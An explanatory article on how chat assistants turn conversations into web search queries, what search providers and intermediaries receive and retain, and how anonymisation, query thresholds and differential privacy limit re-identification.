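# Privacy when chat assistants send users' conversations to search engines: what leaks, and what anonymisation and encryption can prevent

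## How a chat assistant turns a conversation into web searches

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language and keeps track of the conversation. All four can search the web while answering, because their language models learned from text that ends at some date. The assistant writes these searches itself, drawing on what the user has told it, and sends them to a search engine that often belongs to a different company. Such a search is called a generated query. The assistant provider is the company that runs the assistant, and the search provider is the company whose index answers the query, if that is a different company. The privacy problem is that users may think a conversation is private while the queries send parts of it to a search engine.

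In an invented example, a teacher in a small town tells her assistant that she is eleven weeks pregnant, takes lithium (a drug prescribed mainly for bipolar disorder) and has not told her employer. She asks what she should do. The assistant sends three queries: "lithium first trimester risks", "perinatal psychiatrist [town]" and "teacher pregnancy disclosure rights". Together, the queries include her medication, pregnancy, town and job, but not her name.

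Chatbots were writing their own search queries before ChatGPT existed. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) describes the method behind BlenderBot 2, a chatbot from Facebook (now Meta). One model read the dialogue and wrote a search query, Bing returned a list of pages, and another model wrote the reply from the dialogue and the pages. For training data, the researchers paired up crowdworkers, gave one of each pair a search engine, and recorded what that person looked up while chatting. These workers searched in about 85% of their turns, using an average of 1.19 queries each time. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI gave ChatGPT live browsing in 2023, withdrew it because it was getting around paywalls and privacy settings, and then relaunched it as Browse with Bing. By 2025, ChatGPT was searching a good deal more. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 Thinking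 in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, wrote that it would do "an often unreasonable amount of work" on even a trivial question.

### From prompt to query

Chat assistants can search the web without being asked. Google tells developers that its Gemini models analyse the prompt, determine whether a search could improve the answer, write and run one or more queries, and compose a reply from the results. Anthropic likewise lets Claude determine when to search. ChatGPT users can request a search, but the assistant may also start one unprompted. In *ChatGPT Is Secretly Googling Things*, the search marketer Mark Williams-Cook explains that "What do red blood cells do?" triggers no search, because the answer is stable and the model can already supply it, whereas a question about today's news does. The teacher's question combines both kinds. A model may well be able to describe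 the textbook risks of lithium without searching, but it is unlikely to have information on which psychiatrists near her are taking patients. She has no easy way of telling beforehand which of her sentences will trigger a search.

The query is usually short. Microsoft says its workplace Copilot sends a few words based on the prompt, and doesn't send the full prompt unless it is very short, such as "local weather". In Google's example, the question "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes two queries, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024".

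Shortening a conversation into a query removes some private detail. The teacher's "eleven weeks" becomes "first trimester", and the query leaves out her worries about her head teacher. But a search engine needs specific words to return useful results, and those words are often private. The teacher's query has to name the drug, because a search for the risks of an unnamed drug wouldn't help her.

The latest message is rarely enough to search with. Suppose the teacher had mentioned lithium at the start and later typed "should I stop taking it?" A search for that sentence would find nothing useful. *ChatPLUG* (2023), which describes a dialogue system with the same search step, explains that the query is written from several turns because a single utterance may not make clear what its words refer to. So the assistant takes the missing noun from earlier in the conversation and adds it to the query,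 even though the user may have typed it half an hour before with no search in mind.

A search query can also draw on earlier conversations. ChatGPT has a memory feature, which users can turn off, that keeps facts from one chat to the next. Goodwin's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* reports that these memories have been able to shape its searches since April 2025. OpenAI's help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, gives the example of a user who has said that they are vegan and live in San Francisco. When this user asks for nearby restaurants they might like, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". In the same way, a query could include a user's diagnosis even if they had not mentioned it that day.

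ChatGPT estimates a user's general location from their IP address, the number that networks use to deliver data to a connection, and may include that location in the search query. For example, it may rewrite "What are some good restaurants near me?" as "top restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI may also share the general location with the search provider separately. Sharing the device's more exact location is optional and off by default.

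Workplace assistants add documents to the pile. Microsoft says that a file can inform the query when the user is prompting Copilot inside an application such as Word with the document open, or when the prompt names the file. The whole file does not go to Bing, though its theme might. Microsoft publishes a set of examples, using the made-up companies Fabrikam and Contoso, and they are more revealing than one might expect from a help page:

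| What the user asks Copilot | What goes to Bing |
|---|---|
| Who is my manager, and what public information is there about them? | The manager's name |
| We are considering acquiring Fabrikam; summarise its finances and strategy | "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials" |
| What did a certain coworker decide about shipping our Contoso product? | The coworker's name, with "decision about shipping Contoso product" |
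| Summarise our internal clean-energy strategy; has Fabrikam announced anything similar? | "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements" |

In the manager example, the user never typed the name. Copilot looked it up in the company's own data and then sent it out in a web query. The acquisition queries leave out the word "acquisition" but still name the target. The coworker query seems the least justified of the four, because it sent a colleague's name and an internal decision to a search engine when the web had nothing relevant to add to the answer. By contrast, a request to find a document that a coworker wrote last week produces no web query.

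Some chat assistants show users or developers the queries they sent, but only after the search has run. Microsoft lists the exact queries beneath the answer in Copilot Chat, where they stay for 24 hours, but not in the Copilot pane of Word or PowerPoint. Google returns the queries to the developer who built the application, and OpenAI's developer interface usually does too.

### Reading the results and searching again

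A chat assistant often searches more than once before answering. OpenAI says its web search tool can run a search, open a page, and find something within a page. Its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can refine their searches as they read. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first send the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, send "CHS-114 conference 2025".

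The researcher's question did not mention CHS-114, an experimental antibody against CCR8, so the follow-up query is narrower than anything the user said. A competitor who saw only the opening query would learn that somebody is interested in a whole class of drugs, while the follow-up points to one product and to the conferences where its maker might present data. OpenAI adds that the later queries may go to other search providers, so no single provider necessarily receives the whole query stream (the time-ordered series of queries for one task or user).

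### Why conversations hold more than search boxes

People tell a chat assistant more about their situation than they would type into a search box, because each detail improves the answer. The assistant can then draw on everything they have told it when it writes a search query.

Some evidence on how much people disclose comes from chats they made public, sometimes without realising it. In August 2025 researchers gathered ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations that users had shared by link and that search engines or web archives had picked up. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 of them in *Chatbot Confessions* (*Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026). A language model on their own machine searched the users' messages, but not the assistants' replies, for private details and found some in 8,131 conversations, or 8%. Locations were the most common, followed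 by profile details such as names and jobs; health made up under 4% of the disclosures.

The share of conversations containing a disclosure varied with length, and was 20% among the 2,036 conversations too long for the software to process in one piece. In those 407 conversations the researchers counted 1,182 separate disclosures, with 60% in the last quarter of the user's messages and about 13% in the first. If that holds generally, users have disclosed much more private material before a search late in a long chat than before one near the start.

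This finding may not hold generally, because the 407 conversations are less than half a percent of the sample. The authors suggest that people may open up as they grow comfortable with the assistant, or that they may give the background first and the specifics only when the problem requires them. The reason makes little difference to whether a search query leaks those details. Their detector also made mistakes on 200 conversations that human experts had checked. It missed about three in ten of those with private details and flagged locations roughly twice as often as the experts did.

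Mollaeefar and colleagues regard their 8% figure as a lower bound, since people had judged these chats fit to share. They also left out uploaded files, though a manual check found CVs and medical prescriptions among them. They did not compare chats with ordinary search logs. The claim that conversations reveal more than search queries rests on how people use the two, and the study supports it but does not measure the difference.

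### Who can see the searches

Five kinds of observer stand somewhere along the route, and they see quite different things. The table takes them in the teacher's case.

| Observer | For example | What the observer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant provider | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Normally the whole conversation, any memories and files, the queries and the results |
| Search intermediary | A company that fetches or scrapes a search engine's results for the assistant provider | The words of the queries it handles, and when they arrive |
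| Search provider | Bing, Google Search | The words and timing of the queries, and a general location if the assistant provider shares one |
| Network operator | Her internet provider, or the school if she uses its Wi-Fi | That she is using an assistant, and when; if it runs on her own computer, also which sites it contacts |
| Visited website | A psychiatrist's practice, a teachers' union | Which of its pages the assistant opens, and sometimes the query that led there |

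Some of these can be the same company. Google runs both Gemini and the search engine behind it, and Microsoft runs both Copilot and Bing, although it operates Bing as a separate service with its own rules on data.

Google Search Console shows website owners which Google searches their pages appeared in. In 2025, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, the consultants Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić noticed entries there that did not look like searches. They were short texts, some very personal, and each began with a ChatGPT web address. Packer counted about 200. He thinks a fault made ChatGPT search for the entire prompt instead of a few terms from it. If so, the text would have reached Google, the owners of sites that Google matched to it, and possibly an intermediary that handled the searches.

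OpenAI did not confirm that these were users' prompts, and Packer was not completely certain that they were. OpenAI said it had fixed an error that temporarily affected a small number of search queries. Still, the case shows that a website owner may be able to read a query just because the site appeared in the search results, even if nobody visited it.

### Who asked, what they asked, and the pattern of requests

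An observer might learn three different things, and a measure that hides one can leave the others exposed.

Identifiers such as an account number, an IP address or a cookie (a small file that a website uses to recognise a browser) can show who made a search. OpenAI says that it does not give third-party search providers the user's IP address or account information, and Microsoft removes the identifiers of both the user and the user's organisation before sending a query to Bing. The result is called a disassociated query, because it is no longer attached to the user's identifiers, although its wording is unchanged.

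Those words are what the person asked, and removing identifiers doesn't change them. Microsoft's manager query still contains somebody's name. The words can even help identify who asked. The query "perinatal psychiatrist [town]" narrows the possibilities to one small town, and the teacher's three queries together would fit very few people there. This is the mosaic effect, in which queries that are harmless individually reveal something private in combination.

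An observer who cannot read the words in an assistant's requests may still see how many requests there were, in what order, at what times and to which sites. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied assistants that run on the user's own machine and carry out long searches for a single question. These assistants contacted between 70 and 140 different sites per question, in quick bursts unlike a person's browsing. An internet provider watching the connection cannot see the search terms or the pages, but it can see the names of the sites and the timing. Using only the site names and timing, the researchers' model reconstructed prompts that captured over 73% of the originals' purpose and subject matter, on a similarity measure the researchers devised.

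The attack assumes that the user has no VPN or similar relay and that the names of the sites travel unencrypted. It also depends on where the assistant runs. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the searches leave from the company's servers, so the teacher's internet provider would see her connection to ChatGPT but not the list of sites. If she switched to an assistant running on her own laptop to keep the conversation from OpenAI, it would contact the sites over her own connection, and her internet provider could see the list.

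## Who receives the searches and what they may keep

The search provider's terms, and any agreement it has with the assistant provider, determine what happens to a query after an assistant sends it. These agreements are mostly private, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have each published something about where their assistants' searches go. So has Brave, a browser maker that runs its own search engine and sells access to it. The storage periods they give range from zero to 90 days. For searches that go to Bing, OpenAI and Microsoft describe the arrangements without giving a number of days.

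### Which company gets the query

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, searches with Bing. The versions of ChatGPT that employers and universities provide can also use Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. OpenAI is less specific about its consumer plans, saying that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers" and referring users to those companies' privacy policies.

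Gemini's searches stay within Google, but Google offers developers three versions of the feature, with different rules. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) cover apps built through its ordinary developer interface. Businesses on its cloud service come under the rules in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. They can also choose a more restricted product, described in Google's *Web Grounding for Enterprise*. (Grounding is Google's word for basing an answer on search results.)

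Anthropic names its search partner in a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data on its behalf. Shortly after Claude gained web search, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, pointed out that Anthropic had added Brave Search to this list on 19 March 2025. He also asked Claude to search for pelican facts, and the ten results it cited exactly matched Brave's for the same query. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*, a copy of the list from June 2026, still includes Brave under web search for all Anthropic products, and TurboPuffer, a search-database company, for all except Claude for Government. The list gives each firm's purpose and country but not how long it stores data.

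Brave last updated the privacy notice for its search API, the interface through which other companies' software sends it queries, on 3 November 2026.

| Service (date of document or copy) | Recipient | Identifiers | Storage | Advertising and training | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans (August 2026) | Search partners, sometimes several | No IP address or account information; general location may be included | Partner's own policy | Partner's own policy | Users can turn off memory and device location |
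| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu (August 2026) | Bing, and data providers for weather, sport, finance and so on | No user, account, device or session ID and no IP address; approximate location may be included | Microsoft's privacy policy | Microsoft's privacy policy | Administrators can turn search off, for everyone or by role |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2026) | Bing | No user or organisation ID | No period given | No advertising profiles; no training of generative foundation models | Administrators can turn search off; so can users, in work chat |
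| Gemini developer interface (March 2026) | Google | Google receives the whole prompt | 30 days | Paid use: no product improvement. Free use: product improvement, except in most of Europe | No way to turn off storage while using search |
| Gemini on Google Cloud (November 2026) | Google | Logs have no link to a customer or user | Up to 3 days | No training without the customer's permission | No way to turn off storage while using search |
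| Web Grounding for Enterprise (October 2026) | Google | No customer data in logs | None | No stored data to use | Developer chooses this product |
| Claude (June 2026) | Brave, TurboPuffer | – | – | – | – |
| Brave search API (November 2026) | Brave | Nothing that links a query to a person or device, according to Brave | Up to 90 days | Brave gives billing, troubleshooting and abuse prevention as its purposes | Enterprise customers can arrange zero retention |

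### Two sets of promises for the same search engine

The same query can reach Bing under different terms. If the teacher's school provides Copilot and it sends "lithium first trimester risks", Microsoft's Product Terms, its standard contract with organisations, restrict what the company can do with the query. Microsoft agrees to treat it as the customer's confidential information and not to use it to improve Bing, build advertising profiles, track behaviour or train generative foundation models. These queries also have no effect on Bing's rankings, autocomplete suggestions or trending searches, so a colleague would not see hers as a suggestion.

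If the school provides ChatGPT Edu instead, the same words may go to the same search engine. OpenAI tells these customers that Microsoft will process the query under its own privacy policy, and lists no further commitments about advertising or training. OpenAI and Microsoft may have agreed stricter terms, but the school cannot check that from the published documents.

OpenAI makes an exception for ChatGPT for Healthcare, which does not use Bing or the specialist data providers. OpenAI does not explain why, but the exception suggests that it did not want to rely on removing identifiers alone for health organisations.

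Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu can turn search off for the whole workspace or for particular roles. A person with several roles loses search if any one of them has it turned off. The setting does not apply to third-party GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT made by outsiders), so an organisation that wants no searches at all would have to restrict those separately.

### Google's thirty days, three days and none

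When an app built on the Gemini developer interface uses Google Search, Google stores the prompt, any context the developer supplied and the answer for 30 days. It stores them to produce the results and search suggestions, and may also use them for debugging and testing. If the teacher were using such an app, Google could store "eleven weeks" and her worries about her head teacher, which the query would have left out.

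Developers can apply to Google for zero data retention, under which Google clears prompts and responses before writing its logs. But Google said in May 2026 that developers could not disable the 30-day storage that applies when an app uses search. A developer might therefore arrange for Google to keep nothing, later add web search to the app, and have Google store users' conversations for 30 days.

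Google gives weaker protection to developers who do not pay. It uses what they submit to improve its products, and human reviewers may read the submissions after Google has disconnected them from the developer's account. Google tells these developers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information, but the people using their apps may never see that advice. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applies the paid service's data rules to free use too.

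In May 2026, Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, an earlier version of the same page, gave a storage period of 30 days on Google's cloud. By late November, Google had cut this to a maximum of three days. The logs now contain queries derived from users' prompts and accompanying context, with no link to the customer or its users. Google still offers no way to turn the storage off.

Google directs customers who need zero retention to Web Grounding for Enterprise, which logs no customer data but searches a smaller index. Google selects this part of its web index to suit healthcare, finance and the public sector, and updates fast-changing content every six hours and the whole index every 24. It recommends the ordinary version to anyone who wants the best and freshest results. For the teacher, both indexes would probably include guidance on lithium, but the smaller one might omit the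 website of a psychiatrist in a small town. Zero retention protects her against a later breach, subpoena or change of policy, but Google's servers still have to read her query to answer it.

Google also requires these apps to show users the queries. It returns them as Search Suggestions, small buttons that the app must display unaltered beside the answer. The buttons help users see what the assistant has sent. But tapping one opens Google's results page for that query, where Google's general terms of service apply. The user's own browser makes this request and sends her IP address and any Google cookies she has, which can link her identity to a query that Google had first received without it.

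### Controller and processor

European data protection law, the GDPR, gives companies that handle personal data one of two roles. A controller decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles it for the controller, under the controller's instructions, and may not use it for its own purposes.

The roles determine who is answerable to the user. While the teacher types into her school's Copilot, Microsoft is a processor and the school would normally be the controller, so she asks the school if she wants to see or delete the conversation. When Copilot sends a query to Bing, Microsoft becomes the controller of that query and must handle such requests itself. But Microsoft has removed the identifiers, so it may be unable to find her query. The GDPR allows a controller to refuse a request if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless that person supplies information that makes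 identification possible.

The school signed the terms that cover the conversation, but the query falls under the Microsoft Services Agreement, which is between Microsoft and each user, and under Microsoft's general privacy statement. The commitments in the Product Terms take precedence where they conflict with either.

As of June 2026, Microsoft lists three protections that cover Copilot conversations or Microsoft's business services but do not extend to generated queries:

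- The Data Protection Addendum, the contract under which Microsoft acts as the customer's processor.
- Compliance with HIPAA, the American law on health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors.
- The EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's undertaking to store and process European customers' data within Europe.

If a nurse at an Ohio hospital asks Copilot about a named patient with a rare disease and the name gets into the search query, it leaves the part of the service that Microsoft offers as HIPAA-compliant. The hospital's own legal duties still apply, so it must keep patients' details out of the queries or turn off web search. Location can be a similar problem for a German company, whose documents may stay in Europe while a query based on them does not. The Product Terms restrict what Microsoft does with the query, but they do not make up for losing the promise about where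 the data will be.

Customers can avoid all this by turning off Copilot's web search. It is on by default, except in Microsoft's cloud for American government bodies or where an administrator has disabled a broader group of optional online features. Administrators can also turn it off only in Work mode, which draws on the organisation's own files. This looks like the most useful setting for a company worried about queries such as "Fabrikam financials", because it stops the searches most likely to draw on internal material.

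Employees can turn off web search themselves in Copilot's work chat, but not in the separate Copilot Chat. Turning off "optional connected experiences", a privacy setting in Word and Excel, does not turn off web search, though an employee may assume it does.

Microsoft also gives administrators a log of the exact queries, which they can search in an audit or legal investigation, as they already could with prompts and responses. The log shows an organisation what it has sent to Bing, but it also makes the employer a recipient of the search. The teacher has not told her employer that she is pregnant, and if she used a school account, the school's administrators could find her query about disclosure rights in the log. Removing her identifiers before the query goes to Bing would not prevent this.

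### Brave's 90 days

Brave keeps a record of queries for up to 90 days but maintains that they are not personal data in its hands. It argues that it sees only a request from a customer's account and cannot tell which of the customer's users made it. It accepts that the same query may be personal data for the customer, which can link it to a person. Brave therefore leaves search queries out of its data processing addendum and does not regard itself as a processor for them. Under the addendum, however, Brave will follow a processor's rules if a court or regulator finds that the queries contained personal data and that Brave was acting as a processor.

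The argument is strongest for a customer with millions of users behind one account. Even then, it covers only the identity of the person asking, and a query can still contain somebody's name. It is much weaker for a person who runs an assistant on their own computer and pays Brave directly for access, because that account has one user and Brave holds their name, email address and billing details. Customers can also pay for each request in cryptocurrency without an account key, but this leaves a permanent public record of the payment, which others may be able to trace to them.

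Enterprise customers can arrange for Brave to retain no queries unless the law requires it. Brave may therefore keep a search from Claude in its logs for 90 days or not at all, depending on its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's subprocessor list does not cover those terms. The list names Brave as a subprocessor, but under Brave's standard terms it is not a processor of queries. A custom contract between the companies would explain the difference.

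### The Search Console leak

All these terms are based on the assistant sending a short query, as it was built to do. In the Search Console case of autumn 2025, ChatGPT apparently sent whole prompts instead.

*Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* (Belanger, 2025), published by the news site Ars Technica, gave the fullest account. In September, site owners began to find entries of more than 300 characters among the usual short phrases. These contained the user's side of a chat but none of ChatGPT's replies. One user, probably a young woman, asked whether a boy who teased her liked her. Another, apparently an office manager working out how to announce a return to the office, included business details. Jason Packer counted about 200 of these entries, all on one site, and wrote about them in October on the blog of Quantable, his analytics firm.

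Packer and the web consultant Slobodan Manić then tried to work out how the prompts had got there. TechSpot reported that Packer spent weeks trying to reproduce the problem. Every entry began with the address of a ChatGPT page on OpenAI's website, and Manić found that the affected site ranked high on Google when he searched for that address. Google seemed to be splitting the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt" and looking for pages that matched them. This explained why prompts about teasing or office politics were landing on unrelated sites. They could also land on sites that had covered an earlier ChatGPT privacy scandal, because those sites ranked well for the same words. Ars Technica followed the pair's method and found similar entries.

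The prompt box on the page at that address appeared to have two faults. It added the page's address to the start of whatever the user wrote. It also passed ChatGPT a setting, "hints=search", that made ChatGPT search the web nearly every time, even for questions it would normally answer from memory. If the whole text then went to Google as a query, it would look exactly like the entries Packer had found.

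He also concluded that the text had reached Google through scraping, in which software loads the public results page as if a person had searched and copies what is on it. Searches made through an official interface or a private connection, he argued, do not show up in Search Console. His conclusion fitted an August 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited sources saying that OpenAI scraped Google's results to answer questions about current events. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on how Search Console works, and it does not establish whether OpenAI did the scraping or paid another company to do it.

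OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said it had fixed a temporary fault in how a small number of searches were routed. It would not say whether Packer and Manić's explanation was right, and Google declined to comment.

OpenAI gave no figure for the "small number", and ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny fraction could be many people. Packer thought that any prompt that led to a Google search in those two months might have been at risk. Manić asked whether prompts typed on the main ChatGPT site were also affected, and got no answer. It is also unclear what OpenAI fixed. It may have stopped whole prompts from going to Google, or stopped using Google's results altogether.

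The people who wrote the prompts could not reasonably have prevented this, and there appeared to be no way to remove the text from Search Console afterwards. The entries included names only if the writers had typed them. Disassociated queries have the same protection, but it is weaker when the query is a whole paragraph about someone's life.

Conversational text can also reach site owners when nothing has malfunctioned. In August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console*, search marketer Anastasia Kourou noticed entries such as "Yes go on" and "Yes, pricing" in her reports. They came from AI Mode, the chat version of Google Search. Google counts each follow-up message there as a new query and includes AI Mode in the figures it gives to site owners. "Yes, pricing" reveals very little, but a longer follow-up in which somebody explained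 their situation would presumably reach site owners in the same way, even though that person might think of it as part of a conversation with Google.

### Recipients in the middle

If Packer is right about scraping, the prompts may have passed through a company that neither the users nor the site owners knew about. Some businesses sell search results they scrape from Google or Bing. An assistant provider sends its query to one of these intermediaries, which submits it to the search engine and returns the results. The intermediary and the search engine both see the query, and each can keep a record of it.

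Brave's marketing for its own service points out that an intermediary may promise to keep nothing, but it still has to submit the query to a search engine with its own retention policy, and it can't make that company delete anything. Brave is selling the alternative, and it overstates its case when it claims to be the only search API with true zero retention, since Google's Web Grounding for Enterprise also logs no customer data. Brave's point about intermediaries still holds, because a promise binds only the company that makes it. A scraper is also in a poor position to negotiate with the search engine. *ChatGPT's Index, GA Benchmarks, Google Refiles Complaint* (Southern, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google refiled its legal claims against SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results.

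Assistant providers have had fewer ways to search the web without going through an intermediary since Microsoft retired its public Bing search API. Brave says the large search companies now offer outsiders either no direct access or too few queries to build on.

The tools that let users inspect their searches are not designed to show which companies handled a query on the way. Copilot Chat shows the wording of each query and the sites it searched, and Google's suggestion buttons show the wording. The teacher could check every search her assistant made, find nothing troubling, and still not know how many companies had a copy. A subprocessor list can help, as it did with Claude and Brave, but it covers only the companies that the assistant provider has engaged. If one of those companies scraped Google, Google would receive the query without having to appear on the list.

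Chats also leak in two other ways, which people often confuse with leaks through generated search queries. First, many chat sites carry trackers, which are scripts from advertising and analytics companies that can read what is on the page. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) reports that, of 42 chat sites tested in May 2026, 21 leaked conversation titles to trackers and nine leaked prompts word for word. Second, a user may create a public link to a chat, and a search engine may then index the page. Google had indexed nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations this way, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Exposing Peoples’ ChatGPT Secrets*. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) puts the number of indexed Grok chats at more than 370,000.

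## Why searches without a name can still identify a person

Re-identification means working out who a person is from data that doesn't include their name. The best-known case involving searches dates from 2006, when the internet company AOL published its users' search logs.

### User 4417749

On 4 August 2006, AOL's research division posted a file for researchers containing about 20 million searches that more than 650,000 users had made over three months. AOL took it down within days, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online. AOL had replaced each account name with a number but used the same number for every search from that account, so anyone could sort the file by number and read three months of one person's searches.

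In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (2006), the New York Times reporters Barbaro and Zeller describe how they identified AOL user 4417749 from her searches. She had made hundreds, and some, such as "numb fingers" and "dog that urinates on everything", could have come from almost anyone. But she had also searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular housing development nearby. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. When one of them read her part of the list, she said, "Those are my searches." Zeller said finding her had been easy, according to Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006).

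Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so a stranger could have correctly identified her from her searches and still been wrong about her health.

AOL apologised, but the digital rights group EFF objected that the company had also played down the release by saying that no personally identifiable data was linked to the accounts, while conceding that queries can contain such information. AOL had treated the account name as the identifying part of the log, but searches for a town, a surname and a neighbourhood, grouped under one number, identified a user just as well.

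### How three searches narrow to one person

The Arnold case is an example of the mosaic effect. A few searches can be enough to single somebody out, as with the teacher's three queries ("lithium first trimester risks", "perinatal psychiatrist [town]" and "teacher pregnancy disclosure rights"). Her anonymity set is the group of people who could equally well have sent them. We can estimate its size by multiplying the population of her town by the share of people who fit each further fact.

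All the figures here are assumptions, rounded to keep the sums simple. Suppose that 20,000 people live in her town and 60 million in the country. There are 10 births a year for every 1,000 people, so about 2.5 people in every 1,000 are in the first three months of pregnancy at any given time. Of pregnant women, 4% are teachers and one in 1,000 takes lithium. Then:

- 20,000 × 0.0025 = 50 women in the town are in early pregnancy.
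- 50 × 0.04 = 2 of them are teachers.
- 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 of them take lithium.

At least one person fits the description, because somebody sent the queries. A result below one means that the chance of a second such woman in the town is small, here about one in 500, so the teacher is almost certainly the only one.

Each rate has to apply to the group left by the previous step, so the 4% is the share of teachers among pregnant women. This is higher than teachers' share of the whole population because the population includes children and pensioners. The lithium rate is the least certain, and using it here means assuming that pregnant teachers take the drug as often as other pregnant women. But even if the true rate were ten times as high, the chance of a second match would be only one in 50.

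A set of queries can fit only one person without revealing her name. Her head teacher could probably name her at once, but an employee of the search provider would need other records, such as a staff list from a school website. The calculation also holds only if she was searching for herself. Her partner or a friend might have sent the queries for her, as Arnold did for her friends.

Read separately, the queries fit many more people:

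| Query read alone | Whom it fits | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| "lithium first trimester risks" | Women in the country who are in early pregnancy and take lithium | 150 |
| "perinatal psychiatrist [town]" | Women in the town who are pregnant or have a baby under one | 350 |
| "teacher pregnancy disclosure rights" | Pregnant teachers in the country | 18,000 |

The true numbers would be higher, because relatives, doctors and students search for these things too. If the queries were mixed in with millions of others and nothing linked them, a reader of the log would have no reason to think that the woman looking for a psychiatrist took lithium or was a teacher.

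An account number or cookie links queries directly. Assistant providers usually remove these before sending a query, but timing can also help link queries. An assistant may send all three queries within a few seconds. If the search provider records exact times and the assistant provider also passes on a general location, three pregnancy queries arriving together from one area probably belong to one person. The match would be less certain on a busy service, where other users' queries arrive in the same seconds.

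Scattering the queries doesn't help if the assistant puts all the facts into one of them. An assistant trying to be precise might well search for "lithium pregnant teacher [town]", which identifies the teacher just as well as the three queries do together.

### Anonymising a stored log

A company that wants to keep or share its search logs can start by deleting user identifiers, which AOL only replaced. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, which was tested on queries from the search engine DuckDuckGo, would delete cookies and account IDs and record only the day of each search. According to the proposal, this step alone would have prevented the AOL re-identification. That seems right in Arnold's case, because the reporters needed to know that several searches came from one person. This step would not protect someone who typed their own name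 and address into a single query.

Some companies hash identifiers instead. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, and the calculation is impractical to reverse. But an attacker can guess the original text, hash the guess and see whether the strings match. The older and still common kind of IP address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A single graphics card can try a billion a second, so it can get through all of them in under five seconds. Phone numbers are just as easy to guess, and so are email addresses for anyone who has a list of them.

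Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from testing guesses, though anyone with the key still can. The same account also always produces the same string, so a reader of the log can still link one person's searches, as with AOL's numbers.

### Publishing only common queries

Another approach is to release a query only if at least *k* people made it. This is related to k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least *k* − 1 others in everything an attacker might already know about a person.

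Google has used such a threshold since March 2024 in a dataset it offers to rival search engines in Europe. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), the dataset includes a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Google gives figures for a search result only if at least five signed-in users in the same country saw it on the same type of device.

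The rule can still expose a person's search, because one search can determine whether a query is published. Someone who suspects the teacher of searching for an unusual phrase could open 29 accounts, search for the phrase from each one and wait for the next release. If the phrase appears, someone else must have searched for it from a thirtieth account.

The rule also removes nearly all unusual queries. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* puts the loss at between 90% and 100% of unique queries. *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026) reports an estimate from the DuckDuckGo-based proposal that Google left out more than 99% of distinct queries but only about 42% of all searches. The percentages differ because popular queries, such as those for the weather, make up a large share of searches but a tiny share of distinct queries.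 About 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new to it.

Tech Policy Press describes much lighter filters that remove less than 5% of distinct queries. These filters dealt with every problematic case found in a manual check of thousands of queries. But a check of that size would probably miss a problem that occurs once in a million queries, and Google's logs contain billions of queries.

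Many of the queries that assistants write are rare. Fewer than 30 people might ever search for a psychiatrist in a particular small town, and the same is true of the biotech researcher's query, "CHS-114 conference 2025". A threshold protects these users by dropping their queries. To learn from such queries, a search company would have to keep them in a less protected form.

### Differential privacy

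Differential privacy closes the gap that the 29 accounts exploit. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. Take two logs, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes the teacher's searches and the other does not. A method *M* for producing a public dataset is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

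and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far her searches may shift the odds. If e^ε is 10, her presence can make any result at most ten times as likely, apart from δ (delta), a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues applied this to search logs in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009). Their method works as follows:

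1. Keep only the first *d* queries from each user, so that nobody can affect the result too much.
2. Count how often each remaining query occurs, and add a random number to the count. The random number comes from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and mostly gives small values. Its scale is *d*/ε, so a looser cap on queries requires more noise.
3. Publish the query if its noisy count is above a threshold *K*.
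4. For each published query, release a count with fresh noise. The method can do the same for the number of clicks on each search result.

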